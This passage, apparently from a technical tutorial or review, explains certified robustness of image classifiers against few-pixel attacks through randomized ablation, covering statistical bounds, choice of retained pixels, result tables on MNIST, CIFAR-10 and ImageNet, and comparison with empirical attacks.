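Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a margin between the top two labels where this matters. For ablation, this only requires a higher threshold in the majority condition. If p − Δ exceeds about 0.518, a system with 10,000 copies and α = 0.05 will return the certified label at least 95% of the time under any attack within the radius. The higher threshold would reduce the radius for the image with 9,000 votes from 8 to 7.

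### What the failure probability covers

If the program certified one image many times with fresh random copies, at most a fraction α of the runs would return a radius larger than the true vote share supports. This guarantee applies to the procedure before it runs, so it doesn't mean that a particular certificate, once issued, has a 95% chance of being right.

The error probability α = 0.05 applies to each image separately, so in a test set of 10,000 images, some certificates could well be wrong. To be 95% sure that all of them are right, a program could use α = 0.05/10,000 for each image. For 9,000 votes out of 10,000, this reduces the lower bound only from 0.895 to about 0.886, and the radius is still 8.

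Usually the question is how far false certificates could have inflated the certified accuracy. Let A be the measured certified accuracy on m images. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the true certified accuracy is at least

[A − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ε) / m) − ln(1/ε) / (3m)] / (1 − α).

With A = 50%, m = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this gives 46.8% for α = 0.05 and 49.9% for α = 0.001. A median certified robustness measured at α = 0.05 could therefore in principle be slightly too high.

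In practice the error is much smaller, because the formula assumes that every image without a true certificate has the full chance α of receiving a false one. Only images just below a threshold have a chance close to α. With a true share near 0.90 and 10,000 copies, an image one percentage point below the threshold would need a vote count about five standard deviations above its average to receive a false certificate.

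### Bounding the runner-up

The procedure above uses one minus the top share as the upper bound on the runner-up's share. Cohen and colleagues considered this reasonable because, with Gaussian noise, the remaining votes went to one rival much more often than they spread evenly over many. When the votes do spread out, bounding each rival separately lets the program use the gap condition and certify more images.

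Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced SimuEM, which applies the Clopper–Pearson method to each of the c labels with a failure probability of α/c, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. They rejected two established methods for simultaneous intervals. One requires an expected count of at least five for every label, a condition that fails on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 labels receive almost no votes. The other reaches the desired confidence only approximately, so the actual confidence could fall slightly short.

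Jia and colleagues compared the two methods on ablation and found a larger gain with one changed pixel than with the five discussed earlier. The table shows certified accuracy on 500 test images from each dataset.

| Method for the runner-up | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one minus the top share | 70.4% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SimuEM | 74.6% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
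| ImageNet, one minus the top share | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet, SimuEM | 63.4% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 61.6% |

At one changed pixel, SimuEM certifies 21 more of the 500 CIFAR-10 images and 16 more of the ImageNet images. In these extra images, one label leads clearly but has no large majority. On ImageNet with 1,000 retained pixels, one changed pixel gives Δ = 0.020, so a lead of just over four percentage points is enough even if the leading label has only 30% of the votes, whereas the majority condition would require 52%.

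SimuEM does worse than the ordinary method when one rival holds nearly all the remaining votes, or when there are hardly any remaining votes. The separate bounds then don't help, and dividing α among all the labels makes each bound looser. The loss is greatest with many labels and few copies. Suppose all of 1,000 ablated copies of an ImageNet picture receive the same label, with k = 1,000 and α = 0.05. The ordinary method gives a lower bound of 0.997 on the top share and a certified radius of 34 pixels, while SimuEM gives 0.990 and 33 pixels.

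Most of this loss is avoidable. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the program needs an upper bound only for the label with the second-most votes. The true runner-up is one fixed label, and it cannot have received more votes than the observed runner-up, so an upper bound computed from the observed runner-up's count covers it too. The program then divides α between two bounds, however many labels there are. In the example above, this restores the radius of 34. Levine and Feizi avoided the gap condition because many classes would make the estimates too cautious, but that reason doesn't apply to this version.

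### How many copies are enough

Extra copies raise the lower bound toward the observed share, but the gains shrink quickly. The table shows the results for an MNIST image with k = 45 when the top class receives 90% of the sampled votes.

| Copies | Lower bound, α = 0.05 | Radius | Lower bound, α = 0.001 | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.883 | 8 | 0.867 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.895 | 8 | 0.890 | 8 |
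| 100,000 | 0.898 | 8 | 0.897 | 8 |

Two settings are common. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies for selection and 10,000 for estimation, with α = 0.05. Lee and colleagues used 100 for selection and 100,000 for estimation, with α = 0.001. When Levine and Feizi repeated their certification with the stricter settings, their medians on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same.

This is partly because moving from one setting to the other raises the lower bound in the table by only 0.2 percentage points, from 0.895 to 0.897, while each additional pixel on MNIST requires another three to six points. Only images very close to a threshold gain a pixel, and the network has to run about nine times as often. The repeated run also settles the concern about false certificates at α = 0.05, since the formula for the whole test set subtracts very little at α = 0.001.

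Very large samples are more useful with Gaussian noise than with ablation, because the Gaussian certified radius keeps growing as the vote share approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues calculated that certifying an L2 radius of four times the noise's standard deviation, with 99.9% confidence, takes about 100,000 copies that all receive the same label. Ablation reaches its maximum radius with far fewer copies. On MNIST with k = 45, a unanimous vote certifies the maximum of 11 pixels after 151 copies at α = 0.05, or 348 at α = 0.001. On ImageNet with k = 1,000, certifying the maximum of 34 pixels takes about 700 copies at α = 0.05, or 1,600 at α = 0.001.

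### Stopping early

Since clear cases need so few copies, a program could save most of the work by stopping as soon as the answer is certain. Checking an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound after every batch would raise the risk of a false certificate, because each check gives a lucky sample another chance to produce one. Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which provide a new interval after each vote and keep below α the chance that any of them is wrong.

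One of his constructions checks the votes only when the number of copies reaches a power of two. At 2^j copies, it uses a failure probability of α/(j(j + 1)), and these probabilities add up to α over all possible checks. If the votes on an MNIST image were unanimous, with k = 45 and α = 0.05, this schedule would certify the maximum radius after 512 copies instead of 10,000.

His other construction uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the true share were p. If the share is p, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α times the starting amount is at most α, so the program can rule out p once the money reaches that amount. The program can use the same bets to test every possible value of p.

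Voráček tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.001. The betting method needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image could be certified at an L2 radius of 0.5. An earlier method, which checks at four fixed sample sizes and divides α equally among them, needed 1,976. Both are far below the usual 100,000. The experiments covered only L1 and L2 attacks, but the methods require only independent votes with a fixed probability, so they are also valid for ablation. For a target of 8 pixels on MNIST, the program would keep sampling until it could determine whether the vote share was above or below 0.878.

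He also tightens the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is more conservative than necessary, by adding a random number to the calculation. This helps most with nearly unanimous votes, where ablation is already close to its ceiling, so it would rarely add a pixel to the certificate.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that does not keep the guarantee. The method runs the network once on the original image and estimates how noise would affect the output by treating most of the network as linear near that image. It then turns the estimate into a simple probability distribution, draws 100,000 artificial votes from it and applies the Clopper–Pearson method to those votes. This was 14 times as fast as ordinary sampling on CIFAR-10 and up to 494 times as fast on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-power computer.

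Lin and colleagues present the results as formal guarantees, but their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the artificial votes, not the difference between those votes and the base classifier's real ones. Their results suggest that this difference is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling certified 0.8% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, while the new method certified 81.1%. At their noise level, that radius requires a true vote share of at least 84%, and 100,000 real votes would have confirmed nearly every share that high. Most of the extra certificates therefore almost certainly do not reflect the network's real votes on noisy images.

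The method also does not apply to ablation. Its theory assumes Gaussian noise, and its linear approximation is meant for small changes to the image, but ablation removes most of the pixels.

In the same experiments, with networks trained on noise, Voráček's betting method, which uses confidence sequences, came within 0.6 percentage points of the certified accuracy of ordinary sampling. It took about an eighth of the time on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth on ImageNet.

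### Mistakes that invalidate a certificate

Most implementation errors don't cause a program to fail visibly. It still prints a radius, but the radius may be too large.

- **Reused samples.** Besides choosing the label and bounding its share with the same votes, a programmer may retry an image that just missed a certificate. With α = 0.05, fourteen fresh attempts can give an image that deserves no certificate a better than even chance of getting one. Adding copies to a failed sample and testing again at the same α is also invalid, as Voráček notes, because the failed test has already used up the accepted chance of error.
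- **Retained sets that are not uniformly random.** Suppose a program picks the 45 retained MNIST pixels only from the central 20 by 20, where most of the digit lies. An attacker who changes eight central pixels then affects 62% of the copies, not the 38% that the formula for Δ assumes. Each image also needs many independent sets at test time, even if training shared one set across a minibatch. A stored list of sets is risky too, because an attacker who knows it can target the pixels that appear most often.
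- **Preprocessing that mixes pixels before ablation.** If a program blurs the image with a 3 by 3 filter, one changed pixel can alter nine pixels of the blurred image. A radius of 8 for the blurred image then doesn't cover even one changed pixel in the original. Resizing has a similar effect, so a certificate for a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture counts pixels after resizing, not pixels in the original photograph.
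- **Colour channels counted as pixels.** Suppose a program keeps 225 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, chosen separately, but calculates Δ as if it had kept 75 of 1,024 whole pixels. The retained fraction is the same, but an attacker who changes seven whole pixels changes 21 values. About 80% of the copies then contain a changed value, compared with the 41% that the program assumes.
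- **Copies that influence each other.** Many networks contain batch normalization, which during training rescales each input using averages over the whole minibatch. If a programmer leaves it in training mode, a copy without any changed pixels can receive a different label because other copies in its batch contain them. The proof requires identical copies to receive the same label, so it no longer applies.

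## Choosing how many pixels to keep

The number of retained pixels, k, affects the certified radius in two opposite ways. Keeping more pixels helps the network label more copies correctly, which raises the vote share. But more of the copies then contain a changed pixel, so an attack can overturn more votes. On MNIST, at least one of four changed pixels appears in 9.8% of the copies with k = 20, 21.1% with k = 45 and 42.1% with k = 100. To certify four pixels, the majority condition therefore requires vote shares above 59.8%, 71.1% and 92.1%, respectively.

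### Where the best k lies

Under the majority condition, an image with vote share p has a certified radius of about (d/k) · ln(1 / (1.5 − p)). Keeping more pixels reduces d/k but raises p, which increases the logarithm. The best k maximizes the product of these two factors.

Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 network gives realistic numbers for this calculation. Its test accuracy on single ablated copies equals the correct label's average vote share, so the table is calculated for a hypothetical image with exactly this share at every k.

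| Retained pixels k | Average vote share | d/k | Logarithm | Approximate radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.7% | 41.0 | 0.080 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 68.3% | 20.5 | 0.202 | 4.1 |
| 75 | 74.1% | 13.7 | 0.275 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 77.9% | 10.2 | 0.327 | 3.3 |
| 125 | 80.5% | 8.2 | 0.364 | 3.0 |
| 150 | 83.2% | 6.8 | 0.403 | 2.8 |

The radius is largest at k = 50. Doubling k halves d/k, so the radius stays the same only if the logarithm doubles, which requires squaring 1.5 − p. From k = 25 to k = 50, the vote share p must rise by 7.1 points to keep the radius the same. It rises by 10.6, so the radius grows. From k = 50 to k = 100, p must rise by 14.9 points but rises by only 9.6, so the radius shrinks.

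Once an image's vote share reaches 79.3%, doubling k cannot enlarge its radius at all, because even a unanimous vote would not be enough. For smaller steps, setting the derivative of the approximate radius to zero gives the condition for the best k:

k · dp/dk = (1.5 − p) · ln(1 / (1.5 − p)).

At p = 0.6, the right side is 0.095, so keeping 10% more pixels helps if it raises the vote share by about one percentage point. At p = 0.9, the right side is 0.31, so the same change must raise the vote share by about three points. An image with 90% of the votes can gain at most ten more points, so increasing k further soon stops helping.

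The best k therefore differs between images, but the designer has to pick one k for all of them. An MNIST image with a unanimous vote at k = 45 has a certified radius of 11. With k = 20, its radius would be at least 12 as long as the top class still received 77% of the votes. A difficult image whose top class receives 52% of the votes at k = 45 has a radius of 0, and it might need a larger k to reach a radius of 1.

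### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Levine and Feizi trained a separate network for each k and certified it with the majority condition. In the tables below, the ceiling is the radius that a unanimous vote would certify, computed from the exact formula for Δ.

| MNIST, retained pixels k | Accuracy | Median certified robustness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.32% | N/A | 101 |
| 10 | 74.90% | 0 | 52 |
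| 15 | 86.09% | 0 | 35 |
| 20 | 90.29% | 3 | 26 |
| 25 | 93.05% | 5 | 21 |
| 30 | 94.68% | 7 | 17 |
| 35 | 95.40% | 7 | 15 |
| 40 | 96.27% | 8 | 13 |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 |
| 50 | 97.16% | 7 | 10 |
| 60 | 97.78% | 7 | 8 |
| 70 | 98.18% | 6 | 7 |
| 80 | 98.37% | 5 | 6 |
| 90 | 98.58% | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 | 5 |

The median rises to 8 pixels at k = 40 and 45, then falls to 4 at k = 100. While it is rising, the votes limit it, because the ceiling is still far above it. From k = 60 onwards, the median stays within one pixel of the ceiling, so nearly all of the later decline comes from the falling ceiling. Levine and Feizi preferred k = 45 to k = 40 because it gives slightly better accuracy for the same median.

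In the rows for 10 and 15 pixels, the median is 0 although the classifier labels 75% and 86% of the images correctly. With k = 15, a changed pixel appears in 1.9% of the copies, so a vote share of 52% would certify a label against one changed pixel. Fewer than half of the images reach that share. For the other correctly labeled images, the correct label wins with less than a majority, and the remaining votes go to several other digits.

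| Dataset | Retained pixels k | Retained fraction | Accuracy | Median certified robustness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 2.4% | 68.41% | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 4.9% | 74.21% | 7 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 7.3% | 78.25% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 9.8% | 80.91% | 6 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 125 | 12.2% | 83.25% | 5 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 14.6% | 85.22% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 1.0% | 52.75% | 0 | 69 |
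| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.0% | 61.00% | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 4.0% | 62.50% | 11 | 17 |

On CIFAR-10, the median certified radius peaks at 7 pixels for k = 50 and 75, close to the k at which the calculation with average vote shares predicted the peak. The medians are higher than the radii in that calculation because vote shares vary widely between images. From k = 100 onwards, the median equals the ceiling, so a better network could still raise accuracy but not the median.

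Certification by ablation lowers accuracy, much less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. An ordinary convolutional network reaches 99.1% on MNIST, 2.4 points more than the ablation classifier with k = 45. An unprotected ResNet-18 reaches 93.02% on CIFAR-10, 14.8 points more than the ablation classifier with k = 75. On ImageNet, an unprotected ResNet-50 reaches 76.15%, 15.2 points more than the ablation classifier with k = 1,000. Retaining 150 pixels instead of 75 on CIFAR-10 recovers about half of the lost accuracy but reduces the median certified robustness from 7 pixels to 4.

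### Comparing datasets

| Dataset | Pixels d | Best k tested | Retained fraction | Best median | Median as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 40–45 | 5.1–5.7% | 8 | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 50–75 | 4.9–7.3% | 7 | 0.7% |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 16 | 0.03% |

An ImageNet picture has 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit, but the best median certified radius is only twice as large. This is mainly because the ImageNet network needs 22 times as many retained pixels (k), so the ratio of total to retained pixels, d/k, which sets the scale of the radius, grows only from 17 to 50. The votes are also less one-sided on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes to confuse instead of ten. At the best k, the image at the median has a vote share of about 88% on MNIST and about 78% on ImageNet.

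Image size does not predict the median well, even for small pictures. CIFAR-10 images have more pixels than MNIST digits but a slightly smaller median. Levine and Feizi suggest this is because CIFAR-10 images are visually complex and low in resolution, so each pixel carries a lot of information about the label. Fashion-MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of clothing with the same dimensions as MNIST digits. On this dataset, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) reports a best ablation median of 16 pixels, the same as on ImageNet. A median of 16 on a 784-pixel image is possible only if k is 32 or less, so the network must classify most garments correctly from at most about 4% of the pixels.

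A larger radius on a larger image doesn't necessarily mean more protection. Suppose someone enlarges an MNIST digit to 56 by 56 by turning each pixel into a two-by-two block. Forty-five scattered pixels still show nearly as much of the digit as before, so the vote share hardly changes. For a vote share of 90%, the certified radius rises from 8 to 35 pixels, but 35 of the small pixels cover only about as much of the picture as 8 or 9 of the original ones. The certified share of the image is therefore a fairer way to compare versions of a picture that differ only in resolution.

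### ImageNet images near the ceiling

The ImageNet medians look very different when they cover only the images that the classifier labels correctly.

| Retained pixels k | Median, all images | Median, correctly labelled images | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 16 | 17 |

In every row, the median certificate for correctly labelled images is at least 91% of the ceiling, so for at least half of these images, a better network could add only a few pixels to the certificate.

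The overall median is low because the network mislabels the other images or gets them right by a narrow margin. With k = 500, only about 26% of test images have a certified radius of 63 or more. If the votes were this one-sided on half of all the images, the overall median would rise from 0 to 63. So the main obstacle on ImageNet is that the network recognises too few images from 1% or 2% of their pixels.

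The evidence for these medians is limited. Levine and Feizi tested three values of k on 400 images, and the difference in accuracy between k = 1,000 and k = 2,000 is six images. The best k for the median could easily lie between the values they tried.

### Smaller k with better bounds

The best k was considerably lower in later experiments on the two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd retrained the ablation classifiers with Levine and Feizi's code, as a baseline for a rival method based on fixed groups of pixels. They tried 19 values of k on CIFAR-10 and 20 on MNIST. The best median was 10 pixels on both datasets, reached at k = 15 with 64.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at k = 25 with 93.1% accuracy on MNIST.

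Since the original experiments, k had become smaller and the certification method had changed. The effects of these two changes can be separated using Hammoudeh and Lowd's supplement, which gives medians for each k under both the original method and Jia and colleagues' method. Jia and colleagues' method bounds every rival label separately with SimuEM and uses the gap condition. The accuracies below are for this newer method.

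| Dataset | Retained pixels k | Accuracy | Median, original method | Median, separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 80.1% | 6 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.1% | 7 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 72.8% | 7 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 69.7% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.1% | 6 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 64.7% | 3 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 61.7% | 0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 51.8% | 0 | 3 |
| MNIST | 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 7 |
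| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 8 |
| MNIST | 40 | 96.1% | 8 | 9 |
| MNIST | 30 | 94.5% | 7 | 9 |
| MNIST | 25 | 93.1% | 6 | 10 |
| MNIST | 20 | 90.1% | 3 | 9 |
| MNIST | 15 | 85.2% | 0 | 8 |
| MNIST | 10 | 74.7% | 0 | 6 |

The medians rise by three pixels on CIFAR-10 and two on MNIST only when smaller values of k and separate bounds are used together. With the original method, reducing k never raises the best medians above 7 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on MNIST, and the medians at the new values of k are only 3 and 6. With separate bounds but the old values of k (75 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on MNIST), the medians stay at 7 and 8.

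Networks that see very few pixels spread their mistakes over many labels, so the gap condition can certify images that the majority condition cannot. With k = 15 on CIFAR-10, at least one of ten changed pixels appears in 13.8% of the copies. The majority condition then requires 63.8% of the votes, while the gap condition requires a lead of 27.6 points. A label with 50% of the votes meets the gap condition if its nearest rival has 20%. With k = 75, the majority condition can certify at most nine changed pixels, even with a unanimous vote.

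The improvement must come from the treatment of the runner-up, since Jia and colleagues found negligible differences between the two formulas when both used the same bounds. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead attribute it to Jia and colleagues' tighter certification analysis. They set the failure probability at 0.01%, far stricter than the original 5%, so looser statistics can't explain the improvement.

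On CIFAR-10, raising the median from 7 pixels to 10 reduces accuracy from 78.1% to 64.7%. On MNIST, the first extra pixel reduces accuracy by about half a percentage point and the second by another three. However, the new settings leave more room for better networks to raise the median. With k = 15 on CIFAR-10, a unanimous vote would certify 45 pixels, far above the median of 10.

### Certified accuracy at each radius

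Jia and colleagues plotted certified top-three accuracy against the number of changed pixels for several values of k. With a larger k, the curve starts higher and falls to zero sooner. The ceiling for a list of three labels determines where the curve must reach zero. That ceiling is 27 pixels for their usual CIFAR-10 setting of k = 50 and 68 pixels for k = 1,000 on ImageNet.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's certified accuracies for the top label alone, on MNIST with separate bounds, show the same pattern.

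| Retained pixels k | 0 pixels | 4 pixels | 8 pixels | 12 pixels | 16 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 98.5% | 88.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 97.8% | 88.5% | 39.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 85.7% | 62.4% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 94.5% | 82.5% | 62.3% | 36.5% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 20 | 90.1% | 76.3% | 58.3% | 39.4% | 24.4% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 74.7% | 59.1% | 44.6% | 32.9% | 23.9% | 17.9% |

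The curves for CIFAR-10 cross in the same way, but at smaller values of k.

| Retained pixels k | 0 pixels | 13 pixels | 26 pixels | 39 pixels | 52 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.8% | 27.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 68.1% | 43.1% | 12.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 64.7% | 46.2% | 28.2% | 11.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 61.7% | 47.5% | 34.4% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| 7 | 57.8% | 46.4% | 35.8% | 26.2% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 43.1% | 34.7% | 27.1% | 20.8% |
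| 2 | 38.7% | 33.8% | 29.2% | 25.0% | 21.2% |

In the last row, the base classifier receives only two pixels at a time, yet the vote over many such pairs gives the correct class, out of ten, for 38.7% of the pictures. The colours alone must contain a good deal of information about the class.

At the best k for each radius, the hit probability Δ lies between about 23% and 34% on MNIST and between about 10% and 18% on CIFAR-10. For other datasets, a designer can start by trying values of k that put Δ between roughly 10% and 35% at the required radius.

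Some radii are too large for any k to give a useful classifier. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* includes MNIST results for 25 changed pixels, certified with the original method. Certified accuracy was 7.6% with k = 5, 5.4% with k = 10 and zero from k = 25 onwards. A program that always answers "1" would score 11.35%, because that share of the test digits are ones and no attack can change its answer. Even with separate bounds, ablation reaches only 13.5% at 24 changed pixels.

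On CIFAR-10, the same experiments gave 13.3% with k = 25, the smallest value tried, and 0% with every larger one. That result understated what the method could do. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned k for 25 changed pixels, they got 28.2% with the original method and 36.4% with separate bounds.

### Why the median can mislead

The median certified robustness reduces a curve to one point, which Pal and colleagues call a small slice. That point describes a fairly typical image when accuracy is high, but one of the least robust images that the classifier still gets right when accuracy is close to 50%.

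On ImageNet with k = 500, accuracy is so close to 50% that the median certified radius reaches a given value only if about 95% of the correctly labelled images are certified at that radius. With k = 1,000, only 82% have to be. The median of 0 for k = 500 therefore reflects only the roughly 5% of correctly labelled images with the smallest certified radii. With only 400 test images, sampling error alone could also have pushed accuracy below 50%, leaving no median.

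Choosing k by the median can therefore lead to the wrong classifier. Against 40 changed pixels, the ImageNet classifier with k = 500 certifies more than a quarter of the images, while those with k = 1,000 and k = 2,000 certify none, despite their better medians. On CIFAR-10, k = 5 has a median of only 3, but at 39 pixels it has the highest certified accuracy of any value tested.

Averaging the radius over all images, with mislabelled ones counted as zero, is a poor way to choose k. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that with Gaussian noise and enough sampled copies, a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average. The problem also arises with ablation. With k = 5, a program that always answers "1" certifies 101 pixels on every picture of a one, so its average radius over the MNIST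 test set is 11.5. The real classifier with k = 45 can't average more than 10.6, because its radius is at most 11 and it mislabels some of the digits.

Sun and colleagues recommend fixing the radius first, then looking for the classifier with the highest certified accuracy at that radius. They also recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares so that readers can calculate results for other sample sizes and confidence levels. For ablation, these distributions are directly comparable only between networks with the same k, because a 90% share on MNIST certifies 8 pixels with k = 45 but only 3 with k = 100.

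### A procedure for a required radius

Following that advice, a designer who knows how many changed pixels the classifier must withstand can choose k as follows:

1. Fix the required radius R and the lowest acceptable accuracy on unattacked images.
2. Find the largest k whose ceiling is at least R, which is roughly 0.69 · d/R, and discard everything above it. Pick five or six candidates below it, mainly where Δ at radius R is between 10% and 35%.
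3. Set aside some labelled images for validation and train one network per candidate on the rest.
4. Sample the votes for each validation image and calculate the certified accuracy at R. Use the same condition, number of copies and failure probability as in deployment, because the best k depends on them.
5. Discard candidates that miss the accuracy requirement and pick the one with the highest certified accuracy at R. If several are nearly equal, take the largest k, which usually has the best accuracy on unattacked images.
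6. Certify the chosen classifier once on the test set and report those figures.

For R = 8 on MNIST, the second step rules out every k above 64. If Hammoudeh and Lowd's figures came from a validation set, the choice would be between k = 40, with a certified accuracy of 62.4%, and k = 30, with 62.3%. The better choice would be k = 40, because the classifier then labels 96.1% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 94.5% at k = 30.

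Trying several values of k is practical for small images. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, Hammoudeh and Lowd's CIFAR-10 networks each took about an hour and three quarters to train, and the time varied little with k. Certifying one image with up to 100,000 copies took 5.4 seconds, so certifying 1,000 validation images takes an hour and a half for each value of k, or about nine minutes with 10,000 copies.

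The designer must fix k before the system sees the image it will classify. If the system ran several classifiers on each image and kept the largest certificate, an attacker's pixels could change which classifier it picked, and no single certificate covers that choice. Sun and colleagues note that methods which adapt Gaussian noise to each input usually break the proof as well. Because k is fixed in advance, a curve that joins the best result at each radius describes several classifiers, and a user who deploys one of them gets only the results in that classifier's row of the tables.

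## Checking the certificate against attacks and exact verification

An attack gives an upper limit on a classifier's robustness, and a certificate gives a lower limit. If an attack changes an image's label by altering 31 pixels and the certificate covers 8, the smallest successful attack on that image changes between 9 and 31 pixels. If the two limits are equal, they give the exact robustness.

### An attack on the ablation classifier

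Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier that retains 45 pixels, using the Pointwise attack that Schott and colleagues published in 2019. The attack adds black and white specks to an image until the classifier gets it wrong. It then tries to restore the changed pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the image misclassified, and stops when it can't restore any more. This is a black-box attack, meaning it uses only the classifier's answers.

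The ablation classifier labeled each image by a vote over 10,000 copies, so one pass over 100 changed pixels needs a million runs of the base classifier. Because this takes so much computation, Levine and Feizi attacked only 275 test images. They ran the attack ten times on each image with different random starts and kept the smallest change. They counted an abstention as a success for the attacker.

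| MNIST classifier | Accuracy | Median pixels changed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 9 |
| The same type, with pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 10 |
| Network trained against L∞ attacks | 98.8% | 4 |
| Schott and colleagues' generative model | 99.0% | 16.5 |
| The same type, with pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 22 |
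| Randomized ablation, k = 45 | 96.7% | 31 |

The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat ablation, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence. Levine and Feizi measured only the last row and took the other rows from Schott and colleagues. They used the published attack code, so the attack's implementation should not explain the difference.

The median certificate for the same ablation classifier is 8 pixels, about a quarter of the 31 that the attack needed. With 31 changed pixels, about 85% of the ablated copies contain at least one of them. If the correct label's share of the votes falls from 90% to 50% at that point, it must still win about 43% of the copies that contain changed pixels, but the certificate is calculated as if it loses all of them. Better training could not raise the certificate to 31 pixels, because even a unanimous vote certifies at most 11 with k = 45.

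The true median could also be well below 31. The Pointwise attack restores pixels one at a time, so it can stop at a set of 31 when a different set of 15 would have worked. The random votes also interfere with the search. With 10,000 copies, the measured vote share has a standard error of about half a percentage point, while a fall from 90% to 50% over 31 pixels averages only about 1.3 points per pixel. Counting abstentions as successes lowers the figure instead, but probably by only about one pixel.

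Levine and Feizi avoided gradient-based attacks because the smoothed classifier has no useful gradient. Its base classifier outputs a single label for each copy, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every label the same. An attacker can get around this by averaging the base classifier's class probabilities, which change smoothly. An earlier attack on classifiers smoothed with Gaussian noise did this. Levine and Feizi thought that adapting this idea would change the standard L0 attack too much for a fair comparison with other defences. Their choice is reasonable for comparing defences, but it leaves out the attacks most likely to reduce the figure of 31.

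Sparse attacks have improved a great deal since then. Examples include the gradient-guided swap search described in the first section and σ-zero, a gradient-based L0 attack from 2025. *FocusBranch* uses σ-zero to find vulnerable images before trying to prove the others safe. Both attacks could use averaged class probabilities against ablation. Until an attack this strong has been tried on the same classifier, 31 is best read as a loose upper limit.

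Thirty-one pixels is also more than the 25 that can change how people read an MNIST digit, so some of the successful attacks may have produced images for which a new label was reasonable.

### The comparison with nine pixels

In their abstract, Levine and Feizi argue that the certificate is tight because its median of 8 pixels is close to the 9 pixels needed to fool an unprotected network. This comparison can't show tightness, because the two numbers describe different classifiers. Fooling the unprotected network would still take 9 pixels whether the ablation classifier's true median robustness was 8 pixels or 30.

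On CIFAR-10, the median certificate from randomized ablation is 7 pixels, while Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack fools an ordinary network by changing 5.9 pixels on average. These numbers don't contradict each other because they describe different classifiers. If they described the same one, a typical certificate would be larger than a typical successful attack, which would suggest an error in the proof.

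The 9 pixels are only an upper limit from one attack. Levine and Feizi note that Carlini and Wagner's attack needs a similar number on MNIST, averaging 8.5 pixels. But on one of the MNIST networks in *FocusBranch*, 54 of 100 images have a known adversarial example with at most 6 changed pixels, even though the network was trained against few-pixel attacks. A stronger attack on the ordinary network could lower the 9 without affecting the ablation certificate.

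The comparison does show that the guarantee is large enough to be useful. Someone who replaces an ordinary network with the ablation classifier gets a proof against nearly as many changed pixels as a known attack needed to fool the ordinary one. To judge tightness, the relevant comparison is between 8 and 31 on the same classifier. Levine and Feizi make a more modest claim about those two numbers, which is that they are of the same order of magnitude. (The certificate is still tight in the theoretical sense that the votes alone cannot prove more.)

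### Trying every possible change

For very small attacks, a program can try every possible change. Lee and colleagues did this for their discrete-noise classifier on black-and-white MNIST, where an attacker can only flip pixels. There are 784 ways to flip one pixel and 306,936 ways to flip two. On greyscale images, where each pixel can take 255 other values, there would be about 20 billion two-pixel changes.

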